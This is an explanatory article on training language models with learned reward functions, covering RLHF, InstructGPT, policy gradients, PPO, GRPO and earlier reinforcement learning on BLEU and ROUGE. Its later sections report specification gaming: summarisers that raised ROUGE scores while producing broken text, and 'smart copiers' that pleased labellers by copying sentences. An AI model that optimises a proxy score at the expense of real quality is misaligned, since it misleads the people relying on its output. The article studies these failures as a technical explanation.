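# Learned reward functions as the training objective for language models

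## Language models, fine-tuning and human preference data

A learned reward function is a model, fitted to human judgements, that rates the quality of a text with a single number. Developers use them to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The language model produces an answer, the reward function scores it, and training shifts the language model towards answers that score higher. The best-known form of this method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF usually follows, and partly competes with, a simpler procedure in which people write good answers and the language model learns to reproduce them.

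A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text such as common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the text so far, a language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

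These single steps also fix a probability for a whole text. Call the text that a user supplies the prompt, $x$, and the whole text that the model produces for it the response, $y$, with tokens $y_1$ to $y_n$. The probability of the response is then a product with one factor per token, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, set it out:

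$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} \pi(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})$$

The letter π stands for "policy", a term from reinforcement learning. Here it means the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is", and the model gives probability 0.9 to "Paris" and then 0.6 to the marker that ends the response. The response "Paris" then has probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

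Even a good response has a tiny probability if it is long. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.5, the whole response has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product of the token probabilities into a sum. The number of possible responses is also enormous. In one task used by Ziegler and colleagues, the model wrote only 24 tokens, but a vocabulary of 50,257 allows more than 10¹¹² different texts of that length. Nobody can score them all, so any method that scores responses has to rely on samples.

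### Why a pretrained model does not simply answer

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusts the model's parameters to give a higher probability to the token that came next. The model becomes good at predicting how a text continues, but it may not answer a question, because a text can continue in other ways after a question.

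In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI attributed part of the untruthful and toxic output of its 2020 model GPT-3 to this gap between predicting web text and doing what a user wants. It gave the example of the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with four more requests of the same kind, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a plausible prediction, because such a line probably appears in lists of exercises at least as often as it appears above an explanation for a child.

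Language models often have the ability to answer a question but don't do so reliably. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, gave GPT-3 a short program and asked what one list in it was for. GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options and no explanation, though the researchers note that it answers this question about half the time. Careful prompting helps, such as putting a few worked examples before the request (a "few-shot" prompt).

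Larger and later pretrained models behave the same way. In his online textbook, the RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training of the kind described next, gives only the name and the dates of his presidency.

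### Demonstrations and comparisons

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same training rule as pretraining but different text. People write or choose responses worth copying, called demonstrations, and the model learns to predict them token by token. Yang's *Lecture 7*, from a Stanford course on language processing, shows a human-written response to the moon-landing request. It opens "A giant rocket ship blasted off from Earth" and goes on to describe the landing, a walk on the surface and a safe return with moon rocks. The prompt and response together make one training example. After "A giant", training raises the probability of "rocket" and lowers that of the other tokens overall, then does the same for "ship" and each later token. This lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log-probability the model gives to the supplied response.

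Preference data record a judgement between responses that already exist. Yang's example is a news story about a magnitude 4.2 earthquake near San Francisco, with two candidate summaries. One reads "An earthquake hit San Francisco. There was minor property damage, but no injuries." The other reads "The Bay Area has good weather but is prone to earthquakes and wildfires." A labeller marks the first as better. The prompt, the two summaries and that mark make one item of preference data. The item doesn't contain an ideal summary, and the label only gives the order of the two candidates, so the winner may be mediocre.

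It is hard to get reliable scores from people directly because they have no shared scale. Yang illustrates this with a third summary, which is fluent and on topic but wrongly reports massive damage, and asks whether it deserves 4.1, 6.6 or 3.2. Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and in synthetic tests that comparisons were almost as useful as the scores would have been.

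The comparisons that models learn from are noisy, because the people making them often disagree. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, when they picked the best of four texts for the sentiment task and one of the summary tasks. The labellers Ouyang and colleagues trained agreed with each other on 72.6% of judgements.

A reward model turns human comparisons of responses into a training signal for a language model. It is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one score. Researchers fit it so that the responses people preferred tend to score higher than those they rejected, and it can then score responses that no person has read.

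### One prompt, one response, one score

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action in some situation and receives a number, called the reward. Training then makes actions that earned high rewards more probable in similar situations. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the word "reward" to the study of animal behaviour. The word can mislead, because the number only determines how the training program changes the language model's parameters, and the model doesn't need to enjoy or want it.

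For a language model, the prompt is the situation, the whole response is the action, and the score comes once, at the end. Each prompt is unrelated to the one before. Ouyang and colleagues call this a bandit environment, after the slot machine, which gives one payout per pull. In an Atari game, by contrast, an agent acts thousands of times, and its early moves change what it meets later.

One can also treat each token as a separate action, as the algorithms do when they update the model, but the reward model still scores the complete text. If a 200-token response scores badly because of one false sentence, the score alone doesn't show which sentence it was. Training aims to raise the expected reward, which is the average score of responses sampled from the policy.

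Lambert and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning was developed on control problems and games, where success has a clear definition and an optimal behaviour often exists. A model of human preferences offers no such definition, yet researchers applied the same optimisation methods to language with little change.

### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

The modern method began outside language, with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train agents on tasks for which nobody could write down a sensible reward. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. While the agent acted and learned to raise its predicted reward, people compared clips of its behaviour, and a network kept updating its reward estimates to fit the comparisons gathered so far.

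On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games were less even with 5,500 comparisons, and the Qbert agent never learned to beat the first level from human labels. People tend to remember the simulated hopping robot, which learned to do backflips and land upright each time from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

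Christiano and colleagues intended the method for tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but can't necessarily demonstrate it. In the backflip task, for example, a person can't work the joints of the hopping robot but can tell at a glance whether it has landed on its foot.

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI brought the method to language models two years later. They used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and asked labellers to pick the best of four outputs. In two of the tasks, the model continued a passage from a book with either positive sentiment or vivid physical description. With 5,000 comparisons per task, people preferred the tuned model to the untuned one 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for description. The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 comparisons, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source and skipped the preamble,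 and Ziegler and colleagues called them "smart copiers". Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but not to a baseline that copied the article's first three sentences. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were treating copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues, continued earlier work on summarising Reddit posts and established the training sequence that later work followed. Researchers start with a model that has undergone supervised fine-tuning (SFT), collect human choices between pairs of summaries, fit a reward model to those choices, and train the policy against it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

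Ouyang and colleagues then applied the sequence to the general run of requests that customers sent to OpenAI, and called the resulting models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. The training sets were small by the standards of pretraining:

| Stage | Training prompts | What the labellers supplied | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | one demonstration per prompt | the SFT model |
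| Reward modelling | 33,207 | a ranking of 4 to 9 responses per prompt | a reward model with 6 billion parameters |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 31,144 | nothing | InstructGPT |

A ranking of four responses gives six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine gives 36, so the reward model was trained on roughly ten times as many comparisons as prompts. The last stage, reinforcement learning, needed only prompts because the reward model scored the responses. It also included a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model and, in the final version, some pretraining text, which limited the drop in performance on standard benchmarks. For the largest model, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

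For the main result, labellers compared model outputs on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (± 3 points), and 71% of the time (± 4) when GPT-3 was given a few-shot prompt. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

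Those figures compare the whole recipe with no fine-tuning. The comparison with the SFT model isolates the reward, and there InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time (± 2). This is decent evidence that the later stages added something, but InstructGPT started as the SFT model and then benefited from human labour on 33,207 further prompts. A fair comparison of the two methods would have put the same labour into more demonstrations for the SFT model, and the 73.4% figure doesn't show how that model would have done.

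Ziegler and colleagues had warned that when the same labellers train and evaluate a model, a preference for its outputs shows that the model has fitted their judgements, but not whether those judgements capture what people care about. Ouyang and colleagues partly addressed this concern by recruiting a separate group of labellers who had produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the training labellers. However, both groups came from the same vendors, and OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions.

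These 2022 results come from models that are now several generations old, and they are of historical interest. RLHF has since become one part of a longer sequence of training steps that developers call post-training. Lambert's RLHF Book lists it alongside SFT and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that scores outputs with a check, such as a match with a known answer, instead of a reward model.

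Christiano and colleagues trained robots on a learned reward because people could judge a backflip but not perform one. That reason applies less clearly to language, since someone who can tell a good summary from a bad one can usually write a passable summary too. InstructGPT's contractors wrote thousands of demonstrations before they ranked any outputs, and the model trained on those demonstrations alone did better than GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt. This raises the question of why a language model should be trained on a learned reward when people can write good answers for it to imitate.

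## Matching a given answer and maximising expected reward

SFT and reinforcement learning both adjust the same network parameters in many small steps, but they optimise different quantities. Most arguments for or against a learned reward stem from that difference, so exact definitions are useful.

### The two objectives

Let θ stand for the model's parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy that they define. The training data for SFT are a set $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts $x$, each with a supplied response $y^*$. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, average the cross-entropy loss over this set. With $N$ demonstrations, that comes to

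$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{(x,\,y^*) \in \mathcal{D}} \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

The logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token, each conditioned on the supplied text before that token. In the moon-landing demonstration, the model has to predict "rocket" after "A giant" even if it would never begin its own answer with those words.

Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, state the objective of RLHF in this form, where $r$ is a reward model fitted to human preference data:

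$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x, y)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, and the subscript shows what is averaged over. The formula also works for any other rule that turns a prompt and a response into a number. The negative of J is a loss to minimise.

Both formulas are averages, but over different texts. The cross-entropy loss averages over a fixed dataset of responses, and the parameters only affect how probable those responses are. J averages over responses that the current policy generates, so changing the parameters changes which texts enter the average. An answer that the policy never generates contributes nothing to J, however good it is. The cross-entropy loss doesn't depend on the quality of the responses the model generates.

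### Why training can't differentiate through sampled text

Training improves either quantity by following its gradient, the direction in parameter space that increases the quantity fastest. For SFT, this gradient is routine to compute because the log-probability of a fixed text is a smooth function of the parameters, which standard software can differentiate.

The gradient of J can't be found by sampling a response, scoring it, and calculating how the score would change if the parameters moved slightly, because text is discrete, with nothing halfway between "Paris" and "Lyon". Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and the random draw produces "Paris". If a small change to a parameter raises the probability to 0.5001, the same random draw almost certainly still produces "Paris", with the same score, so the derivative is zero. At a few exact parameter values the draw switches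 to another word and the score jumps, so the derivative doesn't exist there. A reward model is a neural network and can be differentiated, but the chain of derivatives breaks at the sampling step before it. Other kinds of reward, such as a person's verdict, have no derivative at all.

The way out is that J is smooth even though a single sampled score isn't. For one prompt, J is a sum over all possible responses, and its gradient follows directly:

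$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This is correct but useless in practice, because the sum has far too many terms to compute and doesn't have the form of an average that samples could estimate. One step of calculus repairs it. The derivative of a logarithm is $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, so $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$. Substituting gives

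$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Now the gradient is an average over the policy's own responses, so a program can estimate it by sampling a few. The reward appears only as a multiplier, so the program doesn't need its derivative. Researchers call this expression the policy gradient, and the simplest algorithm that follows it is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Yang and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, both derive it through the same step.

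### A worked example: name a large city in France

One can compute both gradients exactly when the list of possible answers is short enough. For example, suppose the policy can answer the prompt "Name a large city in France" with only four responses, each treated as a single unit.

The network produces a raw number for each candidate answer, called a logit, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If one logit rises and the others stay fixed, that answer's probability rises and the other answers' probabilities fall. If $z_i$ is the logit of answer $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability, the derivative of $\log p_y$ with respect to $z_i$ is $1 - p_i$ when $i = y$ and $-p_i$ otherwise.

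If the supplied answer is "Lyon", this rule gives the cross-entropy update directly. The reward update is the average of the same expression over the policy's own answers, each weighted by its reward, which simplifies to $p_i(r_i - J)$. Here J = 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.73.

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Cross-entropy update ("Lyon" supplied) | Reward update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
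| Paris | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.135 |
| Lyon | 0.2 | 1 | +0.8 | +0.054 |
| Berlin | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.146 |
| "I don't know" | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.043 |

The cross-entropy update pushes down every answer the demonstration didn't give, right or wrong, in proportion to the probability it already had. It therefore pushes "Paris" down the most, although "Paris" is a correct answer. If other demonstrations for the same prompt answered "Paris", their updates would partly cancel this one, so how much this matters depends on the dataset.

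The reward update makes both French cities more likely and "Berlin" less likely. It also makes "I don't know" less likely, because that answer's reward of 0.3, though positive, is below the policy's current average of 0.73. An answer therefore becomes more likely only if its reward exceeds the policy's average on that prompt.

"Paris" gains more than "Lyon" for the same reward because the formula multiplies by the current probability. Adding the updates to the logits without scaling raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.500 to 0.544, but that of "Lyon" only from 0.200 to 0.201. A good answer that the policy almost never writes gets almost no increase in its logit. If "Lyon" had started at 0.001, its reward update would have been below 0.001, while its cross-entropy update would have been 0.999.

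The SFT update still increases expected reward, but by less than the reward update does. Adding a tenth of each update to the logits raises the expected reward from 0.730 to 0.731 with the SFT (cross-entropy) update and to 0.734 with the reward update. The cross-entropy gain is small because most of the probability that "Lyon" gains comes from "Paris", which has the same reward. If the program repeats the cross-entropy step for long enough, the policy will always answer "Lyon" and its expected reward will reach the maximum of 1.

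### SFT as a policy gradient with a weight of one

Both gradients multiply $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the direction that makes a response more probable, by a weight. In SFT the response comes from the dataset and the weight is always 1, while in REINFORCE the response comes from the policy and the weight is its reward. If the policy samples "Lyon" and gets a reward of 1, the update is −0.5, +0.8, −0.2, −0.1, the same as in SFT. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes SFT as a policy gradient with a fixed dataset and the weight held at 1.

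The gradients in SFT and RLHF are both sums over tokens, but in RLHF a single weight applies to the whole response. The RLHF Book gives a useful intuition for this difference by describing SFT as an update per token and RLHF as an update at the level of the response. The RLHF weight can also be negative once the program subtracts a baseline (described below), so training can directly discourage a sampled response. SFT has no equivalent, since its weight never changes.

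Wu and colleagues take the comparison further and rewrite SFT as if it, too, sampled from the policy:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

In this form, the reward is 1 if a sample exactly matches the supplied response and 0 otherwise, multiplied by one over that response's probability. In the city example, one sample in five would match "Lyon", so a weight of 5 makes up for the samples that don't match. *GFT* (2026) derives the same identity.

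Wu and colleagues attribute unstable training and poor generalisation to the inverse probability, because it becomes very large when the model assigns the supplied answer a low probability. This reading of the algebra seems to me only partly right.

SFT never samples from the policy, so the large weight adds no sampling noise, and each entry of the cross-entropy update on the logits stays between −1 and 1. SFT does, however, push hardest on the target tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

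Their remedy, dynamic fine-tuning, multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability. For "Lyon", this shrinks the update to −0.1, +0.16, −0.04, −0.02, which is exactly the policy gradient for a reward of 1 for "Lyon" and 0 for anything else. Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on 100,000 worked solutions. Its average accuracy on five benchmarks was 15.9% before training, 18.0% after ordinary SFT and 31.6% after dynamic fine-tuning. So the weight on each token can matter a great deal even when the data are the same. But the result comes mostly from mathematics, where the pretrained model already had much of the ability. The method would probably do worse where the demonstrations contain something new to the model, because it gives little weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability.

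*DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, offers some evidence on each of the two differences separately. Its researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct solutions, all weighted equally, taking them either from the initial SFT model or from the policy as it changed. Both versions did about equally well early on, but the one trained on fresh samples later did better. Results improved further when the weights varied with a score and could be negative. That change also replaced a check of the final answer with a reward model trained on such checks, so the weighting may not explain the whole gain.

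### One training step

A step of reinforcement learning on a language model goes roughly like this:

1. The program takes a batch of prompts and samples several responses to each from the current policy. In the main DeepSeekMath run there were 64 responses per question, each up to 1,024 tokens long.
2. The reward model scores each response. Most RLHF systems also charge a KL penalty for drifting away from the reference model, either here or in the loss.
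3. The program subtracts a baseline, which is an estimate of the score the policy typically gets on that prompt. The difference is the advantage: positive for a response that did better than usual, negative for one that did worse.
4. The program multiplies each response's log-probability by its advantage, averages the results, and moves the parameters a small distance in the direction that raises this average. It then samples new responses from the changed policy.

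With every advantage set to 1 and demonstrations in place of samples, the fourth step would be SFT.

Subtracting a baseline may look like tampering with the objective, but it leaves the average gradient unchanged. For any number $b$ that doesn't depend on the sampled response,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

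because the probabilities always add up to 1. The benefit is in the noise. Suppose the program samples one answer to the French-city prompt, and it is "I don't know". Without a baseline, the reward of 0.3 pushes that answer's logit up by 0.27, though the true gradient would lower it by 0.043. If the sample is "Berlin", the reward of 0 produces no update at all. With the average reward of 0.73 as the baseline, "I don't know" goes down by 0.387 and "Berlin" by 0.584. Over all four answers, the baseline cuts the variance of a one-sample update from about 0.32 to 0.10.

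The baseline doesn't remove the noise. A sample of "Lyon" still pushes "Paris" down by 0.135, and only the average over many samples moves it in the right direction.

### PPO: limiting the step

Sampling long responses is slow, so developers like to take more than one gradient step on each batch. Lambert gives one to four as common practice. After the first step, however, the responses come from a policy that is slightly out of date. A correction factor handles this. For each token, the program computes the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that wrote it:

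$$\rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token})}$$

It then maximises ρ × A, where A is the advantage. The ratio ρ starts at 1 and changes as the parameters change. Without a limit on the ratio, a few steps on one batch can greatly increase some probabilities based on a handful of samples.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, restrain it by clipping. PPO maximises

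$$\min\left(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\right)$$

where clip replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range, and ε is often 0.2. Take a token with an old probability of 0.10. If its advantage is positive, the objective rewards increases up to 0.12 and is flat beyond that, so the gradient from that token becomes zero. If its advantage is negative, the push stops at 0.08.

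Taking the minimum matters when a token's probability has moved the wrong way. Suppose the advantage is +1, but updates for other tokens have lowered this token's probability from 0.1 to 0.07. The unclipped term is 0.7 and the clipped term is 0.8, so the minimum is the unclipped term, and its gradient still pushes the probability back up. Clipping therefore removes the incentive to move further in the favoured direction. Probabilities can still move outside the clipping range, because tokens share parameters and an update for one can change the probability of another.

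Schulman and colleagues tested the idea on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Without clipping or a penalty, the average score was −0.39, because on one task the policy became much worse than random. Clipping at ε = 0.2 raised the average to 0.82, while penalising change in the policy raised it to at most 0.74. This is good evidence that reusing a batch without restraint can make a policy much worse. The results offer little guidance on the right ε for a language model, because these policies were tiny networks with two hidden layers of 64 units.

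Clipping limits how much a rare token's probability can rise in one batch. A token with probability 0.001 can only reach 0.0012 before its gradient vanishes, even if it begins the key step of a solution. Lambert describes a later variant, CISPO, that caps the ratio of new to old probability but treats it as a fixed weight, so every token keeps contributing to the gradient.

PPO gets its baseline from a second network, called a value function or critic, which predicts the final score from each point in the response. The critic is another large language model trained alongside the policy. Training therefore involves four models: the policy, the critic, the reward model and the reference model.

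### GRPO: the group as its own baseline

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeekMath introduced, does without the critic. As the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes, the critic is typically as large as the policy, so the saving in memory is considerable. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are:

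$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of response $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average score and $s$ is its standard deviation.

Suppose the policy writes four explanations of the moon landing for a six-year-old, and the reward model scores them 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.255.

| Score | Score minus mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
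| 0.9 | +0.4 | +1.57 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.39 |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.18 |

Training makes every token of the first explanation more probable and every token of the last less probable. The second explanation contributes nothing because its reward equals the group average.

DeepSeekMath points out that comparing answers within a group suits reward models, which usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. If the reward model scores all the answers to one question too high, subtracting the group's mean score removes the excess.

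Dividing by the standard deviation is harder to defend. If the scores had been 0.52, 0.50, 0.495 and 0.485, the advantages would have been the same, even though the gaps are a twentieth of the size and might be only error in the reward model. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division. Lambert notes that this has a drawback, because the division amplifies the advantages of successful responses when only one or two in a group succeed, and the model may have the most to learn from those hard prompts.

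When the program takes only one gradient step per batch, as in the main DeepSeekMath run, the ratio ρ is still 1, so clipping has no effect. The update is close to REINFORCE with a group baseline.

GRPO became popular for mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it also works with a learned reward. Bhaskar and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B by SFT and then by GRPO against a reward model fitted to human preferences. When the model answered without writing out its reasoning first, its average score on three chat benchmarks went from 7.1 to 32.1. Judge models, not people, scored the answers.

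### One score for a long text

A 200-token demonstration gives SFT 200 targets, one per token, but a sample of the same length gets only one score. The credit assignment problem is working out which tokens contributed to that score.

GRPO and REINFORCE give every token in a response the same advantage, so if an otherwise good explanation contains one false sentence and scores badly, training makes the good sentences less probable too. This partly evens out, but only over many samples. A phrase that appears equally often in good and bad responses becomes more probable after some and less probable after others, while a false claim that appears mainly in bad responses becomes less probable overall. Until enough samples accumulate, the gradient contains extra noise from the unrelated phrases.

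PPO's critic allows finer credit assignment. If it predicts a final score of 0.6 before the false sentence and 0.2 after it, PPO attributes the drop of 0.4 to that sentence's tokens. This depends on the critic being right, and *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) observes that the critic is difficult to train when only the last token receives a reward. DeepSeekMath also tried a reward model that rated each step of a solution, which worked better than a single score at the end. Essays and advice, though, don't divide into steps as naturally as mathematical solutions do.

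Response length also affects each token's weight in the update. The usual form of GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each response, so with equal advantages, a token in a 100-token response has four times the weight of a token in a 400-token one. A long bad response therefore gets a weaker correction per token than a short one. Lambert describes two alternatives, averaging over all tokens in the batch or dividing by a fixed maximum length, and says the best choice depends on the training setup.

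### When every response scores alike

If all the responses in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing about the task from that group. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that only the KL term still produces a gradient in this case. Equal scores occur on easy prompts, where every response is right, and on hard ones, where every response is wrong. The hard case is more serious. If the policy finds a good answer once in a thousand attempts, a group of 64 has only about a 6% chance of containing one, whereas a demonstration would supply one immediately.

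*DAPO* (2025) found that the share of prompts with all responses correct kept growing during training, which left fewer useful prompts in each batch. It therefore keeps sampling until every group in the batch has both correct and incorrect responses. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) relates this to how each method treats the standard deviation of a group's rewards: GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO doesn't, and DAPO leaves out the groups where it is zero.

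It is less clear whether the extra sampling is worth the time it takes. DAPO reports reaching the same performance sooner, and argues that generation time depends mostly on the longest responses anyway. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains models to rate image quality, found identical rewards within 3,282 of 20,832 groups (15.75%). Resampling eliminated these groups and improved accuracy slightly, but it required 1.866 times as many samples and made each pass through the data about 40% longer. The researchers went back to plain GRPO because resampling took too long. The two papers may both be right, since DAPO measured the time to reach a given performance and *MR-IQA-2* measured the time per pass.

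Exact ties are mostly a problem for rewards with few possible values, such as right or wrong. A reward model scores responses on a continuous scale, so two different responses will rarely get the same score. With a learned reward, GRPO therefore nearly always has a difference to amplify, and whether the policy improves depends on whether that difference reflects anything people care about.

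## The reward model as a learned loss function

The policy gradient works with any rule that turns a response into a number. Before researchers trained models on human judgements to produce that number, they used existing formulas for grading translations and summaries. BLEU, the standard measure for translation, counts how many of the short word sequences in a machine translation also appear in a human one, and penalises translations that are too short. ROUGE, the usual measure for summaries, mainly counts how many of the words or word sequences in a human-written reference summary also appear in the machine's. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words.

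Both formulas compare wording and ignore meaning. If the reference sentence is "There was minor property damage, but no injuries," the false sentence "There was major property damage, but no injuries" contains seven of the reference's eight words and five of its seven adjacent word pairs. The true sentence "Nobody was hurt and buildings suffered only slightly" contains one of the eight words and none of the pairs.

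### Reinforcement learning on BLEU and ROUGE

In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) used these metrics as the reward. They first trained a network by cross-entropy, then applied REINFORCE to the last few words of each text and gradually extended it backwards to cover the whole text. REINFORCE did not converge in a reasonable time when they started from a randomly initialised network. The full method raised ROUGE-2 for news headlines from 13.01 to 16.22, and BLEU for German–English translation from 17.74 to 20.73.

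They reported no human ratings, but they also scored the headline models on BLEU. The model trained on ROUGE scored 5.80, while the model trained only by cross-entropy scored 8.16. Some of the gain in ROUGE was therefore probably specific to ROUGE, which in this version measured only how much of the reference the output covered and didn't penalise extra words. The headline model trained on BLEU, by contrast, also improved on ROUGE, to 15.1.

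Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, refined English–French models on a variant of BLEU suited to single sentences. The refinement raised the BLEU score of eight models combined from 40.35 to 41.16, but human ratings did not improve. Bilingual raters scored 500 translations from 0 to 6, and their average was 4.46 before the refinement and 4.44 after it.

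The Google researchers suggested that the sample was too small, that the gain in BLEU was too small for people to notice, or that BLEU doesn't match what people value. Their other results help a little in choosing between these explanations. An older translation system had a BLEU score of 37.0 and a human rating of 3.87, and the unrefined neural models scored 3.35 points higher in BLEU and 0.59 points higher in human rating. At that rate, a further 0.81 points of BLEU should have added about 0.14 to the rating, a difference that 500 sentences might not reveal. The result is suggestive at most, but it made Google doubtful enough to leave reinforcement learning out of its experiments on production data.

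A clearer failure came from summarisation. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) trained models on news articles with ROUGE-L, which rewards words that appear in the same order as in the reference. For 100 articles, five people rated each summary's readability and relevance from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
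| Cross-entropy | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning on ROUGE-L | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both objectives combined | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Paulus and colleagues found that the model with the highest ROUGE score produced the summaries people rated worst. One summary, about a Grand Prix that Jenson Button missed, ends "The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." That summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the cross-entropy model's summary of the same article scored 41.58. When the researchers tried ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off mid-sentence.

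In the last row of the table, however, optimising ROUGE, a hand-made metric, did improve the summaries when a cross-entropy term kept the model close to ordinary prose. ROUGE evidently contains some information about quality, but optimising it alone can raise the score in ways that make the text worse.

### Replacing the formula with human ratings

ROUGE compares whole systems reasonably well because its errors partly cancel over thousands of documents. Reinforcement learning requires a harder comparison, between better and worse summaries of the same article. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) tested ROUGE on this task using existing human ratings of five summaries for each of 500 news articles. The rank correlation between ROUGE-L and the ratings was only 0.27. Of the summaries that ROUGE-L scored as good, people also rated 39% as good.

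Böhm and colleagues then fitted a small network to the ratings, using the article and the summary as input, with no reference summary. On articles held out from training, its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.51, and 56% of the summaries it selected were good. This accuracy was mediocre, but the network was still a better reward than ROUGE. They took an existing system that selects sentences by reinforcement learning and replaced its ROUGE reward with the learned one. ROUGE-1 fell from 40.9 to 39.2, while the average human rating on a three-point scale rose from 1.75 to 2.20. The new summaries got the higher rating for 75% of documents and the old ones for 15%. The test used only 20 documents and three raters, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

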